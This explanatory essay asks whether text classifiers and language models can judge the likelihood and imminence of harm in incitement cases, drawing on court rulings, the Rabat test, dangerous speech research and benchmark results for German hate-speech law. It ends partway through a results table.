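# Can text classifiers assess the imminence and likelihood of harm in incitement?

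## What incitement tests ask about likelihood and imminence

Incitement is speech that urges an audience to commit violence, discrimination or another unlawful act, usually against a particular group of people. Most countries punish some forms of it, and social media companies remove it under their own rules. Users post far more than human moderators can read, so the companies also rely on text classifiers, programs that assign a label or score to text. A classifier can search for a slur, a threat or a call to attack somebody. Under many incitement standards, the outcome also depends on how likely the speech is to cause harm and how soon. People disagree about whether a program can judge that from the words.

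Critics of automated moderation argue that text classifiers cannot assess the likelihood and imminence of harm, because both depend on the audience, the speaker's reach and local tensions. Defenders reply that the words are often enough to judge by. Others think that models can assess the risk if someone supplies the missing facts, or that people should set the level of risk while models assess the content. They disagree partly because incitement tests differ considerably in what they require. Most tests combine content elements, which concern what someone said (the group targeted, the act called for), with risk elements, which concern the likelihood of harm and its imminence, or how soon it would come.

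### Risk at the time of speaking

Incitement is an inchoate offence, meaning that the speaker commits it by calling for a crime, whether or not anyone acts on the call. Attempt and conspiracy are inchoate offences too. FIDH (2026), an international federation of human rights groups, relies on this feature in its proposal for an international offence of direct and public incitement to crimes against humanity. Existing forms of liability generally require a completed or attempted crime, which leaves a gap when someone calls for atrocities that never take place.

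A court therefore does not need to find that anyone was harmed, but under most tests it must find some degree of risk, judged as things stood when the speaker spoke. What happened afterwards is weak evidence either way. Speech may have been dangerous even if no violence followed, since the police may have stepped in or the audience may have decided not to act, and a riot may have had other causes.

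### Imminent lawless action in US law

The most demanding of the well-known tests comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). Clarence Brandenburg, who led a Ku Klux Klan group, invited a television reporter to film a rally on an Ohio farm. On film he warned that if the government went on suppressing white people, "there might have to be some revengeance taken". Only the participants and the news crew were present. The Ohio courts convicted him under a 1919 statute against advocating violence as a means of political reform, fined him $1,000 and sentenced him to one to ten years in prison.

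The Supreme Court reversed the conviction. It held that a state may forbid advocacy of force only where the speaker's words are "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and are also likely to produce it. The prosecution must therefore prove intent, imminence and likelihood. Speech can easily meet the imminence or likelihood requirement without meeting the other. If a popular leader calls for an attack next spring, the call may well succeed, but the attack is not imminent. A stranger who shouts "now" at an indifferent crowd wants immediate action but will probably not get it. The Court struck down the statute because it punished mere advocacy, without applying either requirement to the facts of the rally, so the opinion gives no example of how to measure likelihood.

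The U.S. Supreme Court's *Hess v. Indiana* (1973) is such an example for imminence. The case depended on one sentence spoken at an antiwar demonstration at Indiana University. Between 100 and 150 demonstrators had blocked a street, and the sheriff and his deputies were clearing it. As the sheriff passed, Gregory Hess, who was standing off the street, said loudly either "We'll take the fucking street later" or "We'll take the fucking street again"; the agreed facts did not settle which. The majority found that the remark was at best a plea for moderation and at worst advocacy of illegal action at "some indefinite future time". The Court overturned the conviction because Hess had addressed nobody in particular and no evidence showed that his words were intended and likely to produce imminent disorder. Indiana's courts had cited a "tendency to lead to violence", but the Court ruled that a tendency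 was not enough.

Justice William Rehnquist wrote for the three dissenters that a loud sentence spoken while facing a crowd could well be an exhortation, and that it could refer to more or less immediate action against the police. The majority had relied on the word "later", but the alternative version of the sentence has no word indicating delay. Two bystanders provided the evidence that Hess was no louder than the people around him and was not urging the crowd back into the street. The justices had his exact words, or nearly so, and still disagreed about how soon he meant.

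### The six Rabat factors

International human rights law sets a high bar, though probably a somewhat lower one. Article 20(2) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires states to prohibit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. States applied this unevenly. In October 2012, experts convened by the UN human rights office (OHCHR) in Rabat, Morocco, adopted a common threshold test for criminal cases, which appears in OHCHR's *Informe de la Alta Comisionada de las Naciones Unidas para los Derechos* (2013). Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, has since applied the test to social media posts.

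The Rabat test has six factors. A court considers the social and political context at the time of the speech, the speaker's standing with the audience, and intent, for which negligence or recklessness is not enough. It also considers content and form, including how provocative and direct the speech was, and extent, which covers reach, frequency, the size of the audience and whether that audience had the means to act. The sixth factor is likelihood, including imminence. The court must find a "reasonable probability" that the words would move people to "actual action" against the group in question, and the causal link "should be rather direct". Under guidance that the United Nations wrote for its field offices, speech is severe enough to be a crime only if it fulfils all six factors.

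Although imminence appears in the title of the sixth factor, the Rabat experts set no time limit for it and gave no example. A footnote takes its definition of incitement from the Camden Principles, an earlier set of free-speech standards, which define it as statements that create an "imminent risk" of discrimination, hostility or violence. Imminent risk is a looser standard than imminent action, because the risk of an attack can arise today even if the attack would come in a month. The same footnote defines hostility as an intense and irrational emotion, but the sixth factor requires a probability of "actual action", so a court that wanted to punish incitement to hostility alone would have to decide what action to look for.

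The then High Commissioner wrote in the report's introduction that the question depends on local conditions, history and political tensions. She concluded that an independent judiciary is vital for deciding such cases. The test was meant for judges who have evidence and argument before them, and a moderation system that applies it has far less of both.

Even people with time and evidence find the last factor, likelihood, difficult to assess. The Council of Europe's *Toolkit for analysing a case of hate speech*, which gives its author's own views, calls it "probably the hardest and most important test". Under the toolkit, the evaluator considers whether the audience has the means to act, for example because it lives near the targets or holds power over them. The evaluator also rates the probability that the audience will act as low, medium or high, which requires intuiting its motives, with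 its past reactions to similar messages as a guide. The toolkit also counts effects that the message has already produced, which is hard to square with incitement being an inchoate offence, one that can be complete even if no harm follows. A moderator who has to decide within the hour mostly lacks evidence of such effects, though a court can use it months later.

### "Suited" to disturb the peace: German and EU law

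German law requires less. Section 130(1) of the Criminal Code punishes anyone who incites hatred against a national, racial, religious or ethnic group or a section of the population, calls for violent or arbitrary measures against them, or attacks their human dignity by insulting or maligning them. The speaker must do this in a manner "suited" (*geeignet*) to disturbing the public peace, which means the conduct must be capable of disturbing it. The prosecution need not prove that a disturbance, or a concrete danger of one, occurred. *A Legal Approach to Hate Speech* (Zufall, Hamacher and colleagues, 2020) explains that German courts define incitement to hatred in similar terms. The act must be "objectively capable" of creating or intensifying a hostile attitude, and the speaker must intend that result. Researchers have built classification benchmarks on § 130, whose elements depend less on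 the surrounding facts than those of *Brandenburg* do.

EU law lets member states punish incitement without a risk element. Article 1(1) of the Council of the European Union's *Council Framework Decision 2008/913/JHA* (2008) requires them to punish intentional public incitement to violence or hatred against a group defined by race, colour, religion, descent or national or ethnic origin, whether or not anyone is likely to act on it. Denial or gross trivialisation of genocide is covered only when it is done in a manner likely to incite violence or hatred. Under Article 1(2), states may choose to punish only conduct "carried out in a manner likely to disturb public order" or conduct that is "threatening, abusive or insulting". The first option requires an assessment of risk, while a reader could apply the second mostly by looking at the words.

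The drafters left this open because they could not agree on more. They acknowledged in a recital to the Decision that legal traditions differ too much for full harmonisation. In the Council of the European Union's *Statements To Be Entered In The Minutes Of The Council*, Germany recorded its reading that Article 1(2) lets states punish only conduct above "a certain threshold of significance", which their legal systems describe in different ways. Zufall and colleagues turned Article 1 into yes-or-no questions for annotators but left out the optional conditions because only a few states use them. The resulting labels record what a post contains but not how dangerous it was.

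### Probability in the situation and general capacity

These wordings involve two different questions. One is how likely harm was in the actual situation, given the speaker, audience and moment. The other is whether speech of this kind can generally cause harm. Suppose a man hands out leaflets telling residents to drive a minority out of their town, and only tourists waiting for a coach take one. The probability of an attack is close to zero, but leaflets of this kind could still set neighbours against one another.

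*Brandenburg* and the Rabat test both concern the actual probability that incitement will succeed, and the majority in *Hess* expressly refused to accept a mere tendency instead. Germany's Section 130(1) concerns a statement's capacity to disturb the public peace. The distinction matters for classifiers because a reader can estimate much of a statement's capacity from its words, whereas its probability of success also depends on where and when it is made. Capacity still depends partly on context, because German law refers to the manner of the act. How someone published a statement therefore counts, and a statement kept in a locked diary is hardly suited to disturb the peace.

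Ginter and Soo (2022), who teach law at the University of Tartu, compare several language versions of the EU's optional condition in *The 'Public Order' Parachute in Combating Racism and Xenophobia* to establish what "public order" means. The versions also differ in how they describe risk. The English text has "likely to disturb", which reads like a probability, while the German text has *geeignet*, the word for capacity in § 130. Ginter and Soo favour a demanding reading of "public order", drawing on free-movement cases in which the EU's Court of Justice required a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society. They worry that criminal judges will instead equate public order with the absence of public nuisance, the sense familiar from cases about drunkenness and loud music. Almost any offensive remark would then qualify.

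As Ginter and Soo described it in 2022, the Estonian Penal Code punished public incitement to hatred, violence or discrimination only if it resulted in danger to someone's life, health or property. The offence was a misdemeanour unless it resulted in death or another serious consequence, or the offender had committed it before. Words that endangered nobody could therefore lead to a conviction in Germany but not in Estonia. In October 2020 the European Commission opened proceedings against Estonia for failing to transpose the Framework Decision fully, and Ginter and Soo thought the law rather likely to fall short of the minimum standard.

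Courts also differ on how probable the harm must be. Media Defence's *Must Violence or Hatred Actually Result?*, a training text from an organisation that supports journalists in court, illustrates this with *South African Human Rights Commission v Khumalo* (2018). The High Court of South Africa found that Velaphi Khumalo's statements against white people were hate speech because they clearly incited and advocated violence, even though there was no evidence that they had led to any harm. In *Hess*, by contrast, the acquittal rested on the lack of proof that anything was about to happen. The comparison is imperfect, since *Khumalo* was an equality case and *Hess* was a criminal prosecution. Neither "likely" in *Brandenburg* nor "reasonable probability" in the Rabat test comes with a number, so if a model put the chance of violence at 5 per cent, there would be no legal figure to compare it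 with.

### What the words alone can show

The Rabat factors differ in how much a reader can determine from a post alone. The sixth factor, the likelihood of harm, including its imminence, has to be split because a post can show when the speaker wants something done without showing whether anyone will do it.

| Rabat factor | Readable from the text? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Content and form | Mostly | The target, the act called for, the tone and the directness are in the words, except where the speaker uses code |
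| Intent | Partly | Wording and explicit calls are evidence; past conduct, purpose and later reactions are not in the post |
| Imminence | Partly | "Tonight" or "later" shows the timing the speaker has in mind, but not whether people are ready to act |
| Probability of action | No | It depends on the audience's motives, means and opportunity |
| Context | No | A post can mention local tension but cannot establish it |
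| Speaker | No | Status and credibility depend on how the audience sees the person |
| Extent | No | Reach and repetition are facts about distribution |

The meaning of a statement can depend on context that its words don't supply. In its 2012 policy paper *Prohibiting incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence*, ARTICLE 19, a free-expression organisation whose proposals fed into the Rabat process, gives the example of "go to work", which was code for killing during the Rwandan genocide. A reader who didn't know the code would see an ordinary phrase. ARTICLE 19 advises courts to interpret speech using the cultural and linguistic references of the group the speaker is trying to influence.

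Intent raises the opposite difficulty, because a court can read too much into the wording. ARTICLE 19 cites a 2007 decision in which the Supreme Court of Poland considered a placard promising to "liberate Poland" from Jews, among others. The judges found no incitement to hatred, partly because the verb was in the indicative and not the imperative. This comes close to deciding the case on grammar, and a court that had considered who carried the placard, where and before whom might have ruled differently. ARTICLE 19's other signs of intent include the speaker's objectives and whether the speaker repeated the message. The Council of Europe's toolkit adds the speaker's past behaviour towards the group and whether an apology or more incitement followed.

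The speaker's position can change how the same words are assessed. In *Ross v. Canada*, a case about statements against Jews, the UN Human Rights Committee gave weight to Ross's position as a schoolteacher because teachers influence the young. A classifier that received only the text could not distinguish his statements from the same sentences posted by an anonymous account.

### How researchers score a classifier

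Early text classifiers learned from examples that people had labelled, and could do only the task in those examples. A large language model is a neural network that learns from vast amounts of text to predict which words come next. It can also label posts when given written instructions, called a prompt. Researchers compare the labels from both kinds of classifier with labels from people.

Take 1,000 posts, of which lawyers consider 50 to be incitement. A classifier flags 60 posts, and 40 of those are among the lawyers' 50. Its precision, the share of flagged posts that are correctly flagged, is 40 out of 60, or 0.67. Its recall, the share of true cases that it finds, is 40 out of 50, or 0.80. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays low if either is low:

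F1 = 2 × 0.67 × 0.80 / (0.67 + 0.80) ≈ 0.73

The simple rate of agreement would overstate how well this classifier performs. The classifier matches the lawyers on 970 of the 1,000 posts, or 97 per cent, but a program that never flagged anything would match them on 95 per cent. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance, given how often each uses each label. It subtracts chance agreement from the observed agreement and divides the result by the maximum possible gain over chance. Chance agreement here is 89.6 per cent, so kappa is (0.970 − 0.896) / (1 − 0.896), or about 0.71, compared with 0 for the program that never flags anything.

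All these figures measure agreement with whoever supplied the labels. If lawyers mark a post as likely to cause violence and the classifier does the same, its score goes up, even if both are wrong about what the audience would have done. The labels can also be unreliable. Zufall and colleagues had two laypeople and a lawyer annotate German posts. Kappa between pairs of annotators ranged from .52 to .70 on whether a post targeted a group and whether it incited hatred or violence, but only from .33 to .43 on whether it was punishable. The annotators disagreed this much even though they didn't have to consider whether anyone was likely to disturb public order.

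## The case that text alone cannot settle the risk

In the early 2000s Susan Benesch noticed similarities in what political leaders in many countries had said in the months and years before mass violence. She later founded the Dangerous Speech Project, which studies how speech leads to violence and advises governments and internet companies. Benesch told Angwin (2023), in *The Alarming Rise of Dangerous Speech*, that nobody can make a list of words that count as dangerous speech. If she is right, such research cannot supply a list of phrases for software to search for.

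### The dangerous speech framework

In a practical guide from about 2018, the Dangerous Speech Project defines dangerous speech as any expression that can raise the risk that its audience will attack members of another group or approve of such attacks. The definition refers to risk because people commit violence for many reasons, which often they don't fully understand themselves. Anyone who calls speech dangerous is therefore making an "educated guess" about its effect on other people. The category is wider than incitement because it includes speech that only leads people to accept violence by others, and the project does not want to criminalize dangerous speech.

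To make this guess, an analyst considers five elements:

- Message: does it compare the other group to vermin or disease, or present it as a mortal threat?
- Audience: are people already fearful, in economic hardship or surrounded by frightening rumours?
- Social and historical context: have the groups fought before, and do the law and the state protect the group under attack?
- Speaker: does the audience trust, admire or depend on this person?
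- Medium: how many people does the message reach, how often, and do they have other sources of news that they believe?

A reader can learn something from the message alone, because dangerous speech tends to follow a few patterns. One is "accusation in a mirror", in which speakers accuse another group of planning the violence they hope to commit against it. Every example the project has found contains at least one of these patterns, but a pattern does not make a message dangerous by itself. Only inflammatory content and a susceptible audience are always necessary, so even an anonymous flyer can be dangerous. A classifier that reads the flyer has information about its content but not about its audience.

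The project rejects word lists because the same words can be highly inflammatory or benign, depending on who says them, to whom and under what circumstances. One of its examples comes close to changing only the speaker and audience. In November 2017 Jayda Fransen, deputy leader of the far-right group Britain First, shared several violent videos on Twitter, one of them under a false title about a "Muslim migrant". She had 52,776 followers. President Donald Trump, who had more than 42 million, then retweeted the videos. The potential audience for the same content was now about 800 times as large, and a head of state had endorsed it.

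Readers can also respond differently to the same text. Timothy McVeigh, who killed 168 people by bombing a government building in Oklahoma in 1995, drew partly on a racist novel whose characters carry out a similar attack. Other people read the same novel and did not carry out bombings. The project's analysts therefore try to predict a text's effect on the people most likely to commit violence, but they cannot tell from the text whether any of those people will see it.

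### The same speech in different countries

Organisations that work on free expression and on refugees also think much of the risk depends on what might be called situational context, meaning circumstances such as a post's speaker, audience and timing. ARTICLE 19 says an incitement case should start with context, which it places on a spectrum from frequent attacks on the target group to relative peace and prosperity. To estimate likelihood, it advises courts to ask whether the audience understood the speech as a call to act, whether the speaker could influence that audience, whether people had the means to act, and whether the target group had recently suffered violence or discrimination. Wording can help show how the audience understood the speech, but answering the other questions requires information from outside the text.

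ARTICLE 19 also cites *Erbakan v. Turkey*, a case about a speech in a municipal election campaign. The European Court of Human Rights found a breach of the speaker's freedom of expression, partly because nobody had established that his statements created an "actual risk" and an "imminent" danger at the time of the prosecution. His words had not changed since the campaign, but the Court considered how dangerous they were when he was prosecuted.

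The Council of Europe's *Analyse the likelihood of the hate speech generating violent/discriminatory acts* ranks likelihood as probably the hardest test and gives an example of why it depends on the audience. Inciting people against a distant group they will hardly ever meet is much less serious than inciting teachers to discriminate against children from a particular group.

UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, derived its *Hate speech severity assessment* framework from the Rabat test. Drawing on a 2019 report about online hate speech against human rights defenders in Guatemala, UNHCR says that speech that seems low-risk in a country with democratic institutions and the rule of law could be extremely risky in one with corruption, political violence and inequality. It adds that UN investigators in Myanmar had trouble identifying some hate speech against the Rohingya minority because of subtleties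 in the language and the use of fables and allegories.

Unlike the Burmese problem, the Guatemalan problem limits every text classifier. A reader with excellent Burmese and a good knowledge of local fables could work out what the posts in Myanmar meant, but no amount of skill with language would tell a reader whether a threat had appeared in a country where armed men act on threats.

Older criticisms of automated moderation mostly concern meaning. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Countering Dangerous Speech, Protecting Free Speech*, a report on a 2014 seminar, noted that software could not yet tell whether someone was using "cockroach" or "snake" to dehumanise people. The Dangerous Speech Project's guide similarly criticised programs that confused hate speech with posts denouncing it. Both described the software of their time, and a model that processes the whole post can often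 make these distinctions. The argument about risk is more durable because it would apply even to a program that interpreted every sentence correctly.

### The identical-words argument

The argument has three steps:

1. The same words occur in situations where the risk of violence differs.
2. A classifier that receives only the words must give them the same score every time.
3. Its score is therefore wrong in at least one of those situations, however capable it is.

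The same message can carry different risks in different places. In most towns, a warning that strangers are kidnapping children would pass for a safety notice. In India, where such rumours spread through WhatsApp and by word of mouth, mobs killed 33 people between January 2017 and July 2018, according to the Dangerous Speech Project. Many people who share these messages are frightened and do not want to cause violence, so even correctly identifying the sender's intent would not reveal the danger.

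The second step is true almost by definition. Language models can give different answers to the same prompt because they usually choose their words partly at random, but this variation is unrelated to where the post appeared, so it doesn't help the classifier. The third step follows from the other two. A more capable model may estimate the risk better on average, but it still can't distinguish between two situations that give it the same input.

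In *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events*, Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi make a related argument about toxicity, a broad term for abusive or offensive language. They write that most detectors assign a label or score to an isolated text. Yet the same text can be an insult, a quotation or a sign of friendship within a group. Their example is a profane message in Chinese sent to someone who doesn't speak the language. The recipient feels no stress, so by their definition the message has low toxicity in that exchange, whatever the sender intended.

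That definition is open to dispute, because many people would call the message abusive whether or not the recipient understood it. The argument is stronger for incitement, because *Brandenburg* and the Rabat test already make the outcome depend on what the audience is likely to do. It is much weaker where the legal test depends only on a statement's general capacity, as it largely does in German law, because two different situations may then call for the same answer.

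Berezin and colleagues also accept that text-only detectors can measure part of toxicity, namely how far a message violates norms in an assumed or averaged context. A text-only risk score averages over contexts in a similar way.

### A worked example

Take an invented sentence that appears online 1,000 times. On 950 occasions it appears in a calm place, where the chance that it leads to violence is 1 in 100,000. On the other 50 it appears amid riots, where the chance is 1 in 100. Suppose that a classifier somehow knows all these figures but sees only the sentence, so it cannot tell which kind of occasion it is dealing with. Its best single score, in the sense of the one with the smallest average squared error, is the mean risk:

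(950 × 0.00001 + 50 × 0.01) / 1,000 ≈ 0.00051

This is about 51 times too high for the calm places and about 20 times too low for the riots.

| Situation | Appearances | True risk | Text-only score | Expected violent incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 950 | 0.00001 | 0.00051 | 0.0095 |
| Riots | 50 | 0.01 | 0.00051 | 0.5 |

The score still implies the correct overall rate across the two situations, about 0.51 violent incidents per 1,000 appearances, so checking only the predicted number of incidents would not reveal a problem. But the riots account for 98 per cent of the expected violence and only 5 per cent of the posts, and the classifier cannot identify those posts.

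No removal threshold separates the 50 posts that appeared during riots from the 950 that were almost certainly harmless. If a company removes posts with a risk above 1 in 1,000, all 1,000 posts stay up, and if it lowers the threshold to 1 in 10,000, they all come down.

### Two courts on Donald Trump's speeches

American courts have differed on how much weight to give a speaker's words compared with how the audience understood them, as two cases about speeches by Trump show.

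The earlier case began at a campaign rally in Louisville, Kentucky, in March 2016. According to the complaint, protesters disrupted Trump's speech and he responded five times with "get 'em out of here". Audience members pushed and shoved three protesters, and a woman punched one of them in the stomach. The three sued Trump for inciting a riot. A district judge let the claim go ahead because he found it plausible that the words had implicitly encouraged violence.

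In *Nwanguma v. Trump* (2018), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that decision. It divided the *Brandenburg* test into three requirements: the words must explicitly or implicitly encourage violence or lawless action, the speaker must intend that result, and imminent harm must be likely. A claim that fails the first requirement fails however dangerous the crowd was. The court accepted that Trump's words may have tended to provoke a physical response from some supporters, but found that they did not specifically advocate one. He had also said "don't hurt 'em", which in the court's view undercut any suggestion that he was urging violence.

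The judges conceded that they had to consider context, including where and how Trump spoke, but held that the inquiry must focus on the speaker's words, "not how they may be heard by a listener". Judge Helene White agreed that the plaintiffs had no claim under Kentucky law but thought the case was closer. She thought the majority had left out important details of the speech, made too much of "don't hurt 'em", and did not need to decide the constitutional question.

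The Colorado Supreme Court used the same three-part test in *Anderson v. Griswold* (2023) and reached the opposite result about a different speech, which Trump gave to supporters in Washington on 6 January 2021, the day a crowd attacked the Capitol. A group of Colorado voters wanted to keep him off the presidential primary ballot under Section 3 of the Fourteenth Amendment, which disqualifies certain former officials who engaged in insurrection. In the speech, he said the crowd would march "peacefully and patriotically", and nearly an hour later he told them to "fight like hell".

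Peter Simi, a sociologist who studies political extremism, testified that most politicians mean "fight" only symbolically, but that violent far-right extremists in Trump's audience took it literally when he said it. Simi regarded Trump's calming remarks as insincere and as a way to preserve deniability. The majority concluded that the speech was incitement, relying on this testimony, the words themselves, and evidence that federal agencies had identified threats of violence before the speech.

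Simi also described a November 2015 rally where Trump told supporters to get a protester "the hell out of here" and someone then assaulted the protester. The Colorado court treated this as part of a pattern that helped show how supporters would respond in 2021. The Louisville plaintiffs had pointed to similar incidents at other rallies, but the Sixth Circuit set them aside because they concerned Trump's intent, which was not at issue at that stage. The contrast is partly procedural, because the Sixth Circuit had only a complaint before it and declined to consider a video of the rally, whereas the Colorado justices had a trial court's findings and an expert's testimony.

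In *Trump v. Anderson*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2024) reversed the Colorado ruling without deciding whether the speech was incitement. It held that the Constitution makes Congress, not the states, responsible for enforcing Section 3 against candidates for federal office.

A transcript of the Louisville speech would have given a classifier most of what the Sixth Circuit relied on. A transcript of the Washington speech includes both "fight like hell" and "peacefully and patriotically", but doesn't show how extremists in the crowd understood either phrase. Under the Sixth Circuit's approach, text can sometimes be enough to clear a speaker, because a speech that doesn't encourage violence fails the first requirement, but it can't establish liability without further evidence that violence was likely.

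### How large the error is

The identical-words argument proves that no text-only classifier can be right about the risk every time, but it does not show how wrong such a classifier will be. That depends on how often the same words occur in different situations and how much the risk varies between them. Suppose that a share *p* of a sentence's appearances are in dangerous situations, and that the two risks differ by *d*. The smallest average squared error that any single score can achieve is then:

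*p*(1 − *p*)*d*²

The error is zero if the sentence appears in only one kind of situation, or if the risk is the same in both. For a given difference in risk, the error is largest when the sentence appears equally often in each. If 990 of the 1,000 posts in the worked example had appeared amid riots and only 10 in calm places, the best score would have been about 0.0099. That is 1 per cent too low for the riots and 990 times too high for the calm places, but the overestimate would affect only 10 posts.

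Short, general phrases are probably the hardest to assess from text alone. People write "get them out" about politicians, football managers and refugees, in quiet towns and during riots. A post that tells everyone to bring petrol to a named hotel at eight tonight is unlikely to appear word for word in many different situations. Dates, places and names give clues about a post's situation, and a model that has information about recent trouble in the town could use them to raise its estimate of the risk. But a model may have no information about a riot that began after its training ended, and a rumour can describe an attack that never happened.

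According to the Dangerous Speech Project, the speech that comes just before violence is usually the easiest to identify, because its meaning tends to be clear and it often calls for or endorses violence. Speech from months or years earlier is more often ambiguous or coded. If this pattern holds generally, explicit wording is some evidence that violence is near. But the pattern was observed in places where violence did break out, so it doesn't show how often equally explicit posts are not followed by violence.

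An error in the score also does not always lead to a wrong decision. If a direct call for murder exceeds a company's threshold even in the calmest place it appears, the company will remove it everywhere, even if its estimate of the exact risk is wrong. The error matters most for posts that are acceptable in one place and dangerous in another, such as the warnings about kidnappers.

People who know the context can be wrong too. ARTICLE 19 quotes Toby Mendel, who reviewed international cases on incitement in 2006 and found it extremely difficult to draw general conclusions about which contexts make harm more likely. To Mendel, courts sometimes seemed to pick contextual factors to support their decisions instead of reasoning from the context to a decision. The worked example gave the true risks, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100, but a judge or moderator rarely has such figures for a real town on a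 particular evening.

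## The case that text is often enough, and what legal benchmarks show

People who think text is often enough start from the fact that judges and moderators rarely know the true risk either. A moderator reviewing a reported post often sees the post, perhaps the comments around it, and little about who will read it. If a company accepts that moderator's decision, a classifier that understands the same words equally well has no obvious disadvantage. People who take this view do not refute the identical-words argument, but they think the resulting error is usually tolerable for explicit calls to violence and for offences that require only a general capacity to cause harm.

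### What explicit wording reveals

Anyone who wants strangers to join an attack has to tell them whom to attack, and usually where and when. These details make the attack easier to carry out. They are also evidence that the speaker is serious, since people who are just angry seldom include an address.

Such evidence can be strong. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attempt at violence follows 1 in 10,000 posts that call for it. Half of those posts name a place and a time, compared with 1 per cent of the rest. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance of an attempt after a post that names both:

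(0.0001 × 0.5) / (0.0001 × 0.5 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.005

The two details raise the risk about fiftyfold, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 200, without any information about the speaker or the audience. A company could reasonably treat these posts as urgent, even though 199 out of 200 would lead to no harm. The increase depends on the invented percentages and would be smaller if pranksters often named real addresses.

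Meta used wording in a similar way in 2022. After Russia invaded Ukraine, it temporarily relaxed its rules on violent speech, according to a Reuters report carried by TechCentral. Users could call for the death of Vladimir Putin or the Belarusian president, Alexander Lukashenko, unless the post had other targets or contained "two indicators of credibility, such as the location or method". Moderators could apply this rule by counting details in the post. A post that names a building and a weapon looks more like a plan than "Death to Putin", a wish that almost no reader could carry out.

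The rule has limits as a model for classifiers. Details show how seriously someone has thought about an attack, but not whether readers will act on it. A vague message can also be more dangerous than a detailed one, as the kidnapping rumours in India were. Meta's staff had also assessed the situation before any moderator counted details. They made the exception because of the invasion, and one email listed the 12 countries where users could call for violence against Russian soldiers.

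A model's general knowledge can supply some of the meaning that the wording leaves out. In 2022 Zufall and colleagues found that their classifier missed a German chant about building a metro line from Jerusalem to Auschwitz. The chant contains no violent verb and names no group, but anyone who knows what happened at Auschwitz understands it. A large language model is more likely to recognise the meaning because it is trained on a great deal of text about the Holocaust. The same kind of knowledge helps it recognise which groups have fought each other and which nicknames are slurs.

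The case that text is enough is strongest where the law requires the least. In Germany, for example, § 130 requires only that a statement be suited to disturbing the public peace. Researchers have tested classifiers on this offence more thoroughly than on any other form of incitement.

### Prosecutors and posts that nobody had published

Before training a classifier, Zufall and colleagues checked whether lawyers agree on what § 130 covers. They asked public prosecutors at one of Germany's two cybercrime prosecution centres to judge a set of posts. The prosecutors would have had to open an investigation into every punishable real post, so nine students wrote short texts meant to incite hatred against listed groups, using real hate speech as a guide. The prosecutors relied on their own training to judge 156 of these texts, none of which had a real speaker or had ever had an audience.

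The prosecutors agreed closely, with a kappa of .79 according to *Conditioning Large Language Models on Legal Systems?*, a 2025 study by Ludwig, Zesch and Zufall that reused the invented posts. Laypeople reached .31 when they had only the text of the statute and .48 when they answered a series of simpler questions. Prosecutors could apparently reach consistent decisions from a few lines of text.

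Zufall and colleagues then built a larger dataset of 1,000 German posts. They combined the invented texts with 675 tweets from an earlier research competition, 88 comments collected by an initiative against hate speech and 80 posts found through web searches and court databases. They also switched from § 130 to the EU's minimum standard, so a post counted as punishable if it targeted a protected group and incited hatred or violence. Only 40 posts met both conditions. Of the 425 tweets that the earlier competition had classed as abusive or insulting, 0.9 per cent met both.

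Their classifier, a German language model further trained on these posts, reached an F1 of .39 and found only 28 per cent of the punishable posts. Separate models for the group and the conduct, combined by a fixed rule, did slightly better at .42. F1 differed greatly between the two kinds of conduct, at .72 for inciting violence and .11 for inciting hatred, though the second figure is based on 14 examples.

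### Language models that ignored the law in the prompt

Large language models don't need hundreds of labelled examples, so Ludwig and colleagues tested whether legal instructions could replace the examples. They used 150 of the invented posts and four models: Phi-3, Llama 3.1, Command R+ and Qwen 2. Some prompts gave only the number of a legal provision. Others added the statutory text, broke the offence into steps, or supplied definitions and examples from case law. The researchers averaged the results over six wordings of each instruction, because small changes in a prompt can alter a model's answers.

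The highest kappa in the main comparison was .41, about half the experts' figure. Two models reached it with very different prompts. Phi-3 was asked whether a post was criminally relevant under § 130(1), with no further explanation, and Command R+ was asked whether the post was covered by Article 5(1) of the German constitution, which protects free speech. More detailed legal information often made the results worse.

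Two further checks suggest that the models were not applying the law. In the first, Ludwig and colleagues looked for contradictions, such as a model classifying the same post as protected speech and as a crime under § 130. Command R+ contradicted itself on 60 per cent of posts when the prompts gave only the numbers of the legal provisions, and on 34 per cent when they included the text. Qwen 2 did so on 27 per cent of posts with only the numbers and 38 per cent with the text.

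In the second check, the researchers replaced § 130 with provisions that were unrelated to hate speech or did not exist. A model that followed the instruction would have answered "not relevant" every time, so its kappa with the experts' § 130 labels would have been about zero. Command R+ scored .52 when asked about § 123, which covers trespass, and .41 for § 1000, which does not exist, compared with .32 for the correct section number. Qwen 2 scored between .28 and .37 with the wrong numbers and .29 with the right one.

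The models most likely ignored the section number and judged how hateful each post seemed. Adding the statutory text largely corrected this in Command R+ but not in Qwen 2. Command R+'s kappa fell to between .03 and .07 for the irrelevant provisions and stayed at .32 for § 130. All four models date from 2024 and developers have released much stronger ones since, so .41 is a poor guide to what a current model could do. The check with false section numbers is still a warning about benchmarks in general, because a model can agree moderately well with prosecutors without considering any element of the offence, including the public peace.

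### A logic tree for § 130

von Cossel (2026), in *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping*, took some of the legal reasoning away from the model. In Rulemapping, a lawyer draws a statute as a tree of yes-or-no questions. A language model answers the questions at the ends of the branches, called leaves, with the help of short notes from legal commentaries and court decisions. An ordinary program then combines the answers by fixed rules. Von Cossel is affiliated with a Max Planck Institute and with the Rulemapping Group in Berlin, and ran the experiments on a commercial version of the method.

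The simplified tree for § 130(1) has three parts:

- an attack, meaning incitement to hatred or a call for violent or arbitrary measures
- a protected target, meaning a group, a section of the population or an individual attacked for belonging to one
- suitability to disturb the public peace

A post is punishable only if all three are present. Von Cossel compared a slightly more detailed version of this tree with two ordinary prompts. The long one contained the statute, the definitions and an instruction to work through the elements in order, while the short one asked only whether the post was punishable under § 130(1). The main test used the 868 posts from Zufall and colleagues' dataset on which both lay annotators agreed.

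| Model | Tree: precision / recall | Long prompt: precision / recall | Short prompt: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | .86 / .89 | .49 / .69 | .35 / .89 |
| GPT-4o | .83 / .84 | .34 / .99 | .37 / .91 |
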